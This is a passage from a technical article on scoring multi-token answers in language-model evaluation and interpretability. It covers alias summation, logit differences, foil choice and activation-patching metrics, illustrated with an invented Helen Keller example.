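Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and models because they needed to know which tokens would have come next in the ranking. They averaged each string's log-probability over its occurrences in a test text, fitted a trend to the strings in a window of 5,000 around the vocabulary cutoff, and measured the jump at the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside it. Splitting a string therefore lowered its log-probability by 2.88 nats (units of natural logarithm), making the same characters about 17 times less probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

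The effect was similar at 340 million and 850 million parameters and didn't shrink over the course of training, so it may persist in larger models. But both models are small and were trained mainly on English. The estimate is also an average for strings near the cutoff, so multiplying a particular answer's probability by 2.7 would not reliably correct it. Still, a factor of that size would reverse the earlier example by raising a foil at 0.05 to about 0.135, above the correct answer's 0.10. When one answer is a single token and the other is a split word, a difference of less than about 1 nat is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

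A larger vocabulary doesn't always improve predictions, though. In *How Does a Language-Specific Tokenizer Affect LLMs?*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small model on the same Korean and English text. One had extra Korean tokens, which reduced the average Korean test sentence from about 325 tokens to 126. To the researchers' surprise, the version without the extra tokens was more often right about the next word or character. Both versions started from a model already trained with the old tokenizer, so the new tokens may have had too little training.

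### Competition between wordings

A string's probability can also be low because the model divides probability among several ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. If a model splits probability between "computer" and "PC" but only "computer" is among the options, that option gets only part of the idea's total probability. A less likely idea with only one common name can then score higher.

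*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines competition for an option as the total probability of all its synonyms minus the option's own probability. It also shows that competition can't have changed the model's choice if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even giving all of that probability to the runner-up would not put it first.

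In the Helen Keller example, "Anne Frank" has a probability of 0.24 and "Anne Sullivan" has 0.12. Strings outside these two options have a total probability of 0.64, which is larger than the 0.12 gap between them, so competition from those strings could have changed which option scored higher.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. It is a form of mutual information in which the neutral text comes from the same kind of task as the question. Suppose that "computer" always gets a share *s* of the probability of all wordings for that idea. Then

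P("computer" | question) ÷ P("computer" | neutral text) = [*s* × P(idea | question)] ÷ [*s* × P(idea | neutral text)],

and *s* cancels out. The cancellation is exact only if the share is the same in both texts. A question in formal English might make "computer" more common than "PC", for instance. And even a perfect cancellation leaves a measure of how much the question raised the idea's probability, which is a different thing from how probable the idea is.

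### Adding up the aliases

When the evaluator has a list of aliases, a more direct method is to add their probabilities:

P(right answer | prompt) = Σ P(*a* | prompt), summed over every accepted wording *a*.

For Helen Keller's teacher, this is the total of 0.305 from the earlier discussion of aliases. No single wording puts the right answer ahead.

| What the evaluator compares | Anne Sullivan | Anne Frank | Result |
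|---|---|---|---|
| The reference wording | 0.12 | 0.24 | Wrong |
| The most probable alias ("Annie Sullivan") | 0.135 | 0.24 | Wrong |
| All three aliases added together | 0.305 | 0.24 | Right |

Listing the aliases as permitted answers is therefore not enough. The multiple-choice metrics in lm-evaluation-harness pick the highest-scoring string and then check whether it is correct, so they would pick "Anne Frank" even if all three aliases counted as right. Ding likewise warns that JET does not add up different phrasings, so the wording of an answer affects the result.

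The evaluator has to add probabilities, not log-probabilities, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The probabilities must also have no length correction. Taking the square root of each two-token name's probability would make the three aliases add up to 0.76, which has no meaning as a probability.

No alias on the list should begin with all the tokens of another. The probability of "Anne Sullivan" already includes the probability of "Anne Sullivan Macy", so adding the two would count some outputs twice. The evaluator can leave out the longer name or score both names with an end marker after each. "Sullivan" and "Anne Sullivan" don't cause this problem, because their first tokens differ.

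The foil's aliases should be counted too, or a long alias list for the right answer will bias the comparison in its favour. In the example, the right person leads by 0.065, but 0.10 of the probability goes to first tokens that aren't in the table. If most of those outputs were other ways of writing the foil, "Anne Frank", such as "Annelies Frank", the foil would be ahead again.

### When users see one answer

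If we add up the probabilities of the aliases, the model gives Anne Sullivan more probability than Anne Frank as Helen Keller's teacher, so in that sense it is right. Whether this is the right way to define correctness depends on how people will use the model.

If a product uses greedy decoding, every user sees "Anne Frank", and no user sees any of the three accepted names for Anne Sullivan. The combined probability of those names is therefore a misleading measure of the product's accuracy, and the evaluator should judge the greedy output instead.

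With sampling at temperature 1, the total means that about 305 of every 1,000 users would see an accepted name for Anne Sullivan. The useful figure is then 0.305 itself, because marking the question "right" on the grounds that 0.305 is more than 0.24 would hide the fact that most users get a wrong answer. At other temperatures or with other sampling rules, the evaluator has to recalculate the probabilities or count the right answers in a sample of outputs.

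Some systems sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and return an answer from the largest group. With enough samples, the invented model's largest group would be Anne Sullivan, assuming the unnamed outputs contain no larger group. The total probability over aliases predicts what users of such a system would see, although the single most probable string is "Anne Frank".

The total also suits research on what a model has learned, since a model that splits its probability between "Anne" and "Annie" has not confused two people. The result then supports only the claim that the model favours the right person over the foil, which is weaker than the claim that it answers the question correctly.

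## Choosing the tokens for a logit difference

Researchers who study a network's internal workings often subtract the logit of a single foil from the logit of the right answer. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". All their names were single tokens, so each sentence had only one pair of logits to compare. With longer answers, the evaluator has to choose which tokens to compare as well as which foil to use, and either choice can change the sign of the result.

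### Why the normalising term cancels

Let z(t) be the logit of token *t* at some position, and let Z be the sum in the softmax's denominator there, so that p(t) = e^z(t) ÷ Z and log p(t) = z(t) − log Z. For a correct token *a* and a foil's token *b* at the same position,

log p(a) − log p(b) = [z(a) − log Z] − [z(b) − log Z] = z(a) − z(b).

The term log Z cancels because it is the same for both tokens, so a logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The tokens are equally probable at a difference of 0, and the correct one is twice as probable at 0.69 and about 20 times as probable at 3. If only a third token's logit rises, both probabilities shrink by the same factor and the difference stays the same.

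Logit differences also suit these networks because each component adds a vector to a running total from which the model computes the logits. A component's contribution to the difference is therefore roughly a fixed amount, while its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They recommend calculating several measures, and when the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

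### Why raw logits don't add up

The cancellation works only if both tokens follow the same text. Take two-token answers A = a₁a₂ and B = b₁b₂ with different first tokens. Their log-probabilities differ by

[z(a₁) − z(b₁)] + [z(a₂) − z(b₂)] − [log Z_A − log Z_B],

where Z_A is the normalising sum after the prompt and a₁, and Z_B is the sum after the prompt and b₁. These two sums come from different texts and generally differ. An evaluator who adds up raw logits leaves out the last bracket.

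In the invented Helen Keller example, "Sullivan" has a probability of 0.30 after "Anne", and "Jones" has 0.50 after "Mary". If their logits are 6 and 9, the first names contribute ln(0.40/0.30) = +0.29 to the raw total and the surnames contribute 6 − 9 = −3. The total is −2.71, which favours "Mary Jones". Adding 5 to every logit after "Anne" changes no probabilities, but it raises the raw total to +2.29, which favours "Anne Sullivan". The difference in log-probability is ln(0.12/0.15) = −0.22 in both cases.

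If two answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same log-probabilities and cancel in the difference. The first tokens that differ still follow the same text, so raw logits are enough to compare them. Later tokens follow different text, so comparing them requires log-probabilities.

### Given name, surname, diverging token or full answer

The table compares "Anne Sullivan" with two foils, using the same invented probabilities. A positive number favours the right answer.

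| What the evaluator compares | Against "Mary Jones" | Against "Anne Frank" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given names | ln(0.40/0.30) = +0.29 | 0 | Which given name the model is more likely to start with |
| Surnames, each after its own given name | ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 | ln(0.30/0.60) = −0.69 | How strongly each given name leads to its surname |
| Diverging tokens | +0.29 | −0.69 | Which answer the model favours where they first differ |
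| Full answers | ln(0.12/0.15) = −0.22 | ln(0.12/0.24) = −0.69 | Which full name is more probable |

The model gives "Anne" a higher probability than "Mary", but it doesn't give "Anne Sullivan" a higher probability than "Mary Jones", because "Jones" is more likely after "Mary" than "Sullivan" is after "Anne". Comparing the surnames is the least useful of the four comparisons here, because "Jones" would have the same probability after "Mary" even if the model almost never started its answer with "Mary".

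If "Anne Frank" is compared with another answer that starts with "Anne", the logit difference between the given names is always zero, whatever the model knows, because they are the same token. This zero is easy to mistake for a lack of preference. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for methods that read concepts from a model's internal activations one token at a time. Such a method can't distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee" by the token "black".

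Ties of this kind can be common in questions about universities. Rohweder and colleagues found that most of the university names their model predicted began with "University". Some current research still uses the first token in every case. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does so for multi-token country names, to stay consistent with the original versions of its tasks. A pair like South Africa and South Korea then gets a difference of zero if "South" is a separate token. Evaluators should either compare diverging tokens or count the tied pairs and leave them out of the average.

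Scoring the diverging token gives the same result as scoring the full answer for "Anne Frank" because both names end one token after "Anne". With longer answers, the later tokens can reverse the preference. *BLiMP* (2019) compared the two methods on pairs of nearly identical sentences that test English grammar, such as "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". A model might give the correct sentence a higher probability because "numerous" is more likely after "are", even if "are" is no more likely than "is" after "The cats".

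Both methods gave broadly similar accuracy when averaged over many types of sentence, but results differed for some models and types. Transformer-XL did much worse on subject-verb agreement when the comparison covered the whole sentence. GPT-2 did better with the whole sentence on rules about which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. For research on where in a network a choice arises, the diverging token is usually more practical because it involves only one position and no normalising terms. A claim about which answer the model gives a higher probability overall requires the full-answer log-probability.

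Comparing full answers also requires the same text before both, and preferably the same form of answer. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of how vision-language models revise their answers, puts "Final answer:" before each candidate and compares option letters only with option letters, and written answers only with written answers. It scores each candidate by its mean log-probability per token and also converts the two scores into shares. By that formula, "Anne Sullivan" would get a share of 41% against "Anne Frank", although the model writes "Anne Sullivan" only 12% of the time. According to the paper, the share is only a relative preference between two fixed candidates.

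### What supplying "Anne" changes

To compare "Sullivan" with "Frank", the evaluator has to add "Anne" to the prompt, which changes the question from "Who was Helen Keller's teacher?" to something closer to "Which Anne was Helen Keller's teacher?"

Teacher forcing supplies the opening that the answers share, so a model can favor the correct answer at the diverging token even if it was unlikely to produce that opening itself. Evaluators who use the diverging token should therefore also report the probability of the shared opening.

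Supplying "Anne" also excludes aliases that start differently. In the Helen Keller example, the three accepted names for Anne Sullivan have a total probability of 0.305, against 0.24 for "Anne Frank". The log ratio is +0.24 for these totals but −0.69 at the diverging token. The model assigns more probability to Anne Sullivan overall, but more to Anne Frank once the answer starts with "Anne". The −0.69 figure is the relevant one for studying how the model distinguishes between two people called Anne.

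### Choosing the foil

The foil, the alternative token that the answer is compared with, determines what a logit difference can explain. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". They measured how much each word of the prompt made "barking" more likely than a foil. The important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking", since "stop" suggests that the dog is doing something unwanted.

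They also tested this approach on 12 types of sentence pair from BLiMP, where grammar rules show which earlier word determines the right choice. Explanations that used a foil generally identified that word better than explanations of the correct token alone. This supports using a foil, as long as it differs from the right answer in the way being studied. If a prompt asks for Helen Keller's teacher, the foil "Helen" would mainly test whether the model avoids repeating a name from the prompt. Another teacher's name would better test whether the model knows who taught her.

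A single fixed foil per question gives the clearest comparison, but it ignores the other wrong answers. One alternative is to use the wrong answer with the highest logit. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) had GPT-2 small complete three-letter acronyms, such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". They took the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters, so a positive result means that the correct letter has the highest logit of any capital letter. Another alternative is to average over the foils. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) has models count how often a letter occurs in a word, where the answer is nearly always 1, 2 or 3, and uses the correct number's logit minus the mean logit of the other two.

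The three methods can give different results for the same question. Suppose the correct count is 2, and the logits are 0 for "1", 5 for "2" and 7 for "3".

| Foil | Difference |
|---|---|
| Fixed foil, "1" | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Average of "1" and "3" | 5 − 3.5 = +1.5 |
| Strongest rival, "3" | 5 − 7 = −2 |

Only the comparison with the strongest rival shows that the model would answer "3". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses its average to track how support for the right number builds up inside the network. It adds a second measure that compares the right number's probability with that of the model's prediction.

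The strongest rival can differ between questions and can change when an experiment alters the network, so a change in the score may partly reflect a change of rival. The evaluator should record which rival was used each time. The list of rivals must also exclude aliases of the right answer, or "Annie" could count as a rival to "Anne".

### Averaging or pooling several tokens

Some evaluations have several acceptable tokens on each side of the difference. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average logit of words for living beings minus the average logit of words for inanimate things. The researchers worried that words unsuited to the sentence would dilute the average, so they also tried using only the highest-scoring words on each side, and a difference in average probability. They kept the full average because it covered both categories completely and gave stable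 results across models, while differences in probability fell within a narrow range.

A full average suits a claim about a whole category, but not a list of aliases. Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and taking a root, so one rare wording can pull down the result. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, the score instead adds the probabilities on each side before taking logarithms:

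log [total probability of the accepted tokens] − log [total probability of the opposing tokens].

The accepted tokens are "Acceptable" and "Yes", with and without a capital letter, and the opposing tokens are "Unacceptable" and "No" in the same forms.

In the Helen Keller table, the two methods give scores with opposite signs. The first tokens of the right person's three names are "Anne" (0.40), "Annie" (0.15) and "Sullivan" (0.05). Pooling their probabilities gives 0.60, which scores +0.69 against "Mary" at 0.30, but averaging their logits gives −0.73. Adding a rare alias can never lower the pooled score, but it can make the averaged score negative. Neither figure is a score for the full names, since "Anne" also starts "Anne Frank".

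### What a difference between two names leaves out

When the target and the foil are the same kind of word, the logit difference leaves out everything that makes that kind of word likely. For example, a component that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" doesn't change the difference between them.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) note in *Summing Up The Facts* that the task Wang and colleagues studied involves working out that the next word should be a name, and then working out which name. The Mary-minus-John difference isolates the second step and leaves the first unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues accept that the second step alone is a valid research question, but they think researchers should state what it omits.

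Their own study of factual recall shows that a comparison of this kind can miss components that raise the logits of both answers. They mainly examined Pythia-2.8b, an open model, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, drew on the word "Colosseum" and raised the logits of things connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others drew on "country" and raised the logits of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", largely regardless of the landmark. "Italy" ranked above the other candidates because both groups of heads raised its logit.

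Using "Spain" as the only foil would cancel much of the second group's contribution and could make those heads look unimportant, while using "Rome" would cancel more of the first group's contribution. Chughtai and colleagues therefore compared the right answer with both kinds of alternative. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the alternatives included other facts about the tower, such as "Paris" and "iron", and other countries, such as "China" and "Sudan".

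Wang and colleagues also reported the probability of the correct name, which reflects both steps. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. But the correct name's mean probability was only 49%.

### Positive differences and wrong answers

A positive logit difference means only that the correct token is more probable than the foil. In the invented example, "Sullivan" has a probability of 0.30 after "Anne". Suppose the foil is "Bancroft" (Anne Bancroft played Anne Sullivan on film), with a probability of 0.02. The logit difference is +2.71, but greedy decoding still produces "Frank", which has a probability of 0.60.

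GPT-2 small shows the same gap on the task with two names. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), the correct name had a higher logit than the other name in about 99% of examples but was the model's top prediction in only about 91%, so a third token ranked first in roughly 8%.

Two studies give an even larger contrast. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a mean difference of 3.73, with the correct name ahead of the other on every prompt. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write its answer by greedy decoding, and it named the right person on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Most of the errors came from prompts where the object changing hands was "the keys". The model got 42 of those 45 prompts wrong, compared with 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects. The two studies used different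 prompts, so the scoring method may not account for the whole gap. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also tested five different random samples of prompts and found accuracies between 79.7% and 85.7%.

Averaging logit differences over questions can hide errors even when the foil is the only possible wrong answer. Suppose the difference is +7 on one question and −0.5 on each of four others. The mean is +1, but the model favours the wrong answer on four of the five questions. A few questions with very large differences can also dominate a comparison between two models.

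In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a mean hid what happened on individual questions. They tested Wang and colleagues' proposed circuit, a set of 26 attention heads meant to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between the names. When they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, the circuit recovered 95.6% of the full model's mean logit difference, with an empty circuit counted as 0%. The circuit made the same choice as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

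The full model makes few errors on this task (225 in one set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect the mean. The errors also tend to be close calls that a small disturbance could reverse. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with equally close correct answers, so closeness does not fully explain it. A circuit can therefore match the model's average preference without explaining its mistakes.

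Alongside the mean difference, evaluators should report the share of questions with a positive difference and the share on which the correct token ranks first in the whole vocabulary. For experiments that change the network, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) adds logit flip, the percentage of cases in which the change reverses the sign of the difference. It is also worth reporting the log-probabilities of the correct token and the foil separately, because the difference can rise when the foil becomes less likely even if the correct token becomes no more likely.

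## How target choice affects activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which components of a network contribute to an answer. They copy internal activations from one run of a model into another and measure how the answer's score changes. The components they find depend on how they score the answer and, if it has several tokens, on which tokens they score.

### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

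Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", whose answers are "Paris" and "Rome". The method needs three runs of the model:

- In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
- In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records its output.
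- In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

The normalised restoration score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

restoration = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score).

A restoration of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it brought the score back to its clean value. Suppose the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and it is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The patch raises the score by 6 of the 8 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the restoration is 0.75. Repeating the patched run for every component shows which have the largest effects.

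Patching can go in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising" and copying corrupted activations into a clean run "noising". Denoising shows which activations are enough to restore an answer, while noising shows which ones the model needs to keep it. The two methods can give different results. If an output requires two components, restoring only one doesn't recover the output, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the output, and corrupting one leaves it intact.

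The task about Mary and John suits activation patching because its single-token names keep every word at the same position in both prompts, so activations from one run can replace those at the same positions in the other. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the task partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found therefore explains only how GPT-2 small chooses between one-token names, not how a model completes a longer name.

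### How the metric changes the location

Zhang and Nanda provided early evidence that patching results depend on the metric. They re-examined the hypothesis that models recall a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, which process each position separately, in groups of five neighbouring layers. They summed the effects at the last subject token across all layers and divided the result by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

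| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its tokens | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token's effect is over four times that of the middle tokens if measured by probability, but nearly the same if measured by logit difference. When noise is added instead, which has the larger effect depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda scored the same answer token throughout, so their experiment compares metrics, not target tokens. It still shows that a different score can change where an effect appears, even with the same model, prompts and patches.

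Using probability as the metric can also miss components that work against the right answer. The circuit for the Mary and John task includes two heads that lower the right name's score. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping one name, the right name's average probability fell to 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03 on average. Patching one of the two heads reduced it by 0.022, short of the threshold of about 0.027, so the probability metric missed that head. Logit difference detected both. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads, which logit difference still detected.

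This problem is probably worse for longer answers. The probability of a full name is often close to zero in the corrupted run, so a patch can't lower it much further.

### What each metric can and cannot detect

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the common metrics for patching experiments. The table summarises their advice.

| Metric | What it can detect | What it can miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Small changes in the preference between chosen answers | It ignores components that raise both answers, and can credit a patch that only harms the foil |
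| Log-probability of the right answer | Relative changes in the answer's probability | It levels off near a probability of 1, and can rise because rivals became weaker |
| Probability of the right answer | Changes in how often the model would choose the answer | The same change in a logit can have a large or small effect, depending on the starting point |
| Accuracy or rank | Whether the answer crosses a threshold, such as becoming the top prediction | It ignores contributions that don't cross the threshold, and can give all the credit to the one that does |
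| KL divergence from the clean run | Any change in the model's whole prediction | It includes changes that have nothing to do with the task |

The weakness of logit difference matters most when researchers patch clean activations into a corrupted run. The model usually gives the foil a high probability in the corrupted run, and a patch that only damages the model makes its predictions more even. This lowers the foil's logit and raises the logit difference, even though the model hasn't recovered any knowledge of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the right answer and the foil separately.

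They prefer continuous metrics for exploratory work because many components usually contribute a little each. Accuracy is better for confirming a circuit that researchers have already proposed, when the question is whether the circuit can do the task at all.

### One component for each name

In the invented Helen Keller example, the choice of target token can matter even when the metric stays the same. In the clean run, the model gives "Anne" a probability of 0.40 and, after "Anne", gives "Sullivan" a probability of 0.30. Suppose that replacing Helen Keller with another person lowers the probability of "Anne" to 0.10 and the probability of "Sullivan" after "Anne" to 0.03.

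Now suppose the network has two relevant components. Restoring the given-name component raises the probability of "Anne" from 0.10 to 0.20 and has no effect on the surname. Restoring the surname component raises the probability of "Sullivan" after "Anne" from 0.03 to 0.15 and has no effect on the given name. The table shows the restoration for each component, using log-probability as the score.

| Target | Given-name component | Surname component |
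|---|---|---|
| "Anne" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Sullivan", with "Anne" supplied | 0 | 0.70 |
| "Anne Sullivan" | 0.19 | 0.44 |

For the full answer, the log-probability gap between the clean and corrupted runs is ln(0.12/0.003), or 3.69. Patching the given-name component closes ln 2 = 0.69 of it, and patching the surname component closes ln 5 = 1.61. Scoring only "Anne" would miss the surname component completely, although its effect on the full answer is more than twice that of the given-name component.

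Some components can never affect a first-token score. The model predicts "Sullivan" at the position of "Anne", after it has predicted the given name, and later positions can't influence earlier ones. If the surname component is a head that acts only at that position, patching it doesn't change the first-token score, however important the head is for predicting the surname.

The measured effect also depends on the foil. If the foil is "Anne Frank", patching the given-name component doesn't change even the full-answer difference, because it raises both names' scores equally. Patching either component changes the full-answer difference when the foil is "Mary Jones", provided the patches don't change the probability of "Mary Jones".

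Full-answer scores can also hide opposing effects on individual tokens. A component that doubles the probability of "Anne" and halves the probability of "Sullivan" after it has a full-answer restoration of 0. Reporting each token's log-probability alongside the sum can reveal these effects with almost no extra computation.

Restoration can be high even when the model is unlikely to write the name. Restoring the surname component closes 44% of the gap in log-probability, but the model would still start with "Anne" only 10% of the time. The probability of "Anne Sullivan" is then 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, compared with 0.12 in the clean run.

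### Measures that cover every token

Few patching studies deal with multi-token answers. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), a paper on finding the circuits behind a model's answers to individual prompts, all existing circuit discovery methods use single-token outputs. Tracing a component's effects through several predictions is complicated, and *Query Circuits* reports that no study has fully solved the problem.

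Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes two measures for longer answers. Both use KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let P be the original model's distribution, P′ the distribution after the patch, *p* the prompt, and t₁* to tₙ* the tokens of the reference answer. Next-token patching uses teacher forcing and adds up the divergence at each position:

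KL(P(t₁ | p) ‖ P′(t₁ | p)) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ KL(P(tᵢ | p, t₁*, …, tᵢ₋₁*) ‖ P′(tᵢ | p, t₁*, …, tᵢ₋₁*))

Joint-token patching compares the distributions over whole sequences. For two tokens, it equals

KL(P(t₁ | p) ‖ P′(t₁ | p)) + E[KL(P(t₂ | p, t₁) ‖ P′(t₂ | p, t₁))],

where E is the average over all possible first tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the original model.

The measures differ in which openings they include. Suppose a patch changes the model's prediction only after "Mary", where the divergence is 0.5. With "Anne Sullivan" as the reference, next-token patching gives 0 because teacher forcing always supplies "Anne". Joint-token patching gives 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 because the model starts with "Mary" 30% of the time. If the same divergence occurs only after "Anne", next-token patching gives 0.5 and joint-token patching gives 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20.

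Next-token patching is therefore suited to studying how a model produces a particular answer, and joint-token patching to studying its behaviour as a whole. The joint measure is much harder to compute because the number of possible openings grows quickly with their length. Sun used next-token patching to study how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of up to eight digits, but did not report comparing the two measures.

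Neither measure shows whether a patch helps or harms the right answer. A patch that moves probability from "Frank" to another wrong surname increases the divergence, even if "Sullivan" is as likely as before. Sun notes that researchers can replace KL divergence with another metric.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, compare complete answers directly. They studied how two vision-language models, which process images as well as text, read the value of a bar in a chart. They changed each chart so that the right value changed, then copied activations from the original chart's run into the run with the changed chart. Their score is a full-answer margin:

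margin = log P(original value) − log P(changed value).

Each term is the log-probability of the full answer under teacher forcing, and the restoration formula is the same as before. Niu and colleagues chose this score to avoid reducing multi-token numbers to their first token.

In some of their tests, the height of a bar changed by one axis step of 5 or 10 units. If a bar changes from 21 to 26 and the tokenizer encodes each digit separately, both answers start with "2". A first-token margin would then be 0 in all three runs, and the restoration would be 0 ÷ 0. The full-answer margin still works because it includes the second digit. Differences in length also matter less here than when ranking answers. The margin is between the same two numbers in every run, so a constant advantage for the shorter one cancels out of the restoration.

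Niu and colleagues found that restoring the activations for the area around the changed top of the bar gave an average restoration of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. Restoring the activations for the unchanged part of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49. They used 500 pairs of charts and kept only pairs that both models had read correctly, so the result applies only to correct readings.

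Averaging over tokens is another option. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) patches the attention heads of vision-language models and scores the runs by mean negative log-probability per token, under teacher forcing. In one task the model gives an object's coordinates, and in the other it answers a two-choice question about a spatial relation. Depending on the model, the two tasks shared only two or three of the ten heads with the largest effects on each. The paper concludes that mostly different heads drive the two tasks. This may be right, but the targets were the number tokens for the coordinates and a single answer token for the relation, so some of the difference between the heads could come from the choice of targets.

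The same choice arises when researchers ask which words in the prompt influenced an answer. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give each input token a score for its influence on one target token:

score = M × (βS + γI).

M is the token's estimated share of the information that reaches the target through attention. S uses second derivatives to measure how sensitive the target's log-probability is to the token, and I is the KL divergence that results from masking the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default. For an answer of several tokens, the method adds up the scores for each answer token. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

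Pramanik and colleagues scored only the first answer token on their own dataset of 2,000 passages with questions, but summed the scores across answer tokens in a separate test of longer answers. Since the scores are never negative, the sum can't show that a word in the prompt made the correct given name more likely but the correct surname less likely. The method scores input tokens, not network components, so it can't replace activation patching.

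A brief literature search found no study that ran the same patching experiment with both a first-token target and a full-answer target. So it is unclear how often the choice of target would change which components researchers identify in a real model.

Earlier findings suggest that the choice of target could affect patching results. Ruscio and Thompson's edit often restored the right first token without restoring the right answer. The first token of a long answer also tends to emerge at a later layer than the rest, so patching for the first token and patching for later ones could identify different layers.

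### Claims that a first-token result supports

Suppose restoring a head's activation raises the logit of "Anne" relative to "Mary". This is evidence that the activation helps the model start its answer with "Anne" rather than "Mary" on prompts like those tested. It doesn't show that the head helps the model identify Anne Sullivan, since the same change could also make "Anne Frank" more likely.

A first-token score supports a claim about the whole answer only if the right first token reliably leads to the right answer. Researchers should check this in the patched run as well as the clean one, because a patch can produce the right first token without the rest of the answer.

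The prompts also limit the claim because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching finds components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompt asks about someone whose teacher was also called Anne, the given name may be about equally likely in both runs. Patching then has almost no gap in the first-token score to restore, even if many components distinguish the two surnames. An experiment on how the model chooses the surname therefore needs to score the surname.

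A component that has no effect on the first token may still affect the rest of the answer, as the surname component does in the invented example. Researchers who score only the first token can report that they found no effect on that token, but they can't rule the component out of the circuit that produces the full name.

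## Checking token scores against generated answers

Token scores measure only indirectly what a model will write, so a more direct check is to let the model write its answer and grade the text. Some of the most detailed such checks come from model editing, in which researchers change a fact stored in a trained network (for example, updating Lionel Messi's club to Inter Miami) and test whether the model gives the new answer. Many of these answers are names several tokens long. The usual test scores them token by token under teacher forcing, which supplies the reference answer's earlier tokens at each step.

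### Match rates and whole answers

Researchers who study model editing often report a match rate, the share of the reference answer's tokens that rank first at their positions. Suppose every answer has three tokens, each token is right with probability 0.9 given a correct prefix, and errors at different positions are independent. The expected match rate under teacher forcing is 0.90, but the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. With ten tokens, the expected match rate would still be 0.90, but the chance that the whole answer is right would fall to about 0.35.

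The gap between the token match rate and the share of fully correct answers is smaller when errors cluster in the same answers. With three-token answers, a match rate of 0.90 could mean that anywhere from 70% of answers are fully correct (if each error falls in a different answer) to 90% (if every wrong answer is wrong in all three tokens). An evaluator therefore has to look at the individual answers to determine accuracy.

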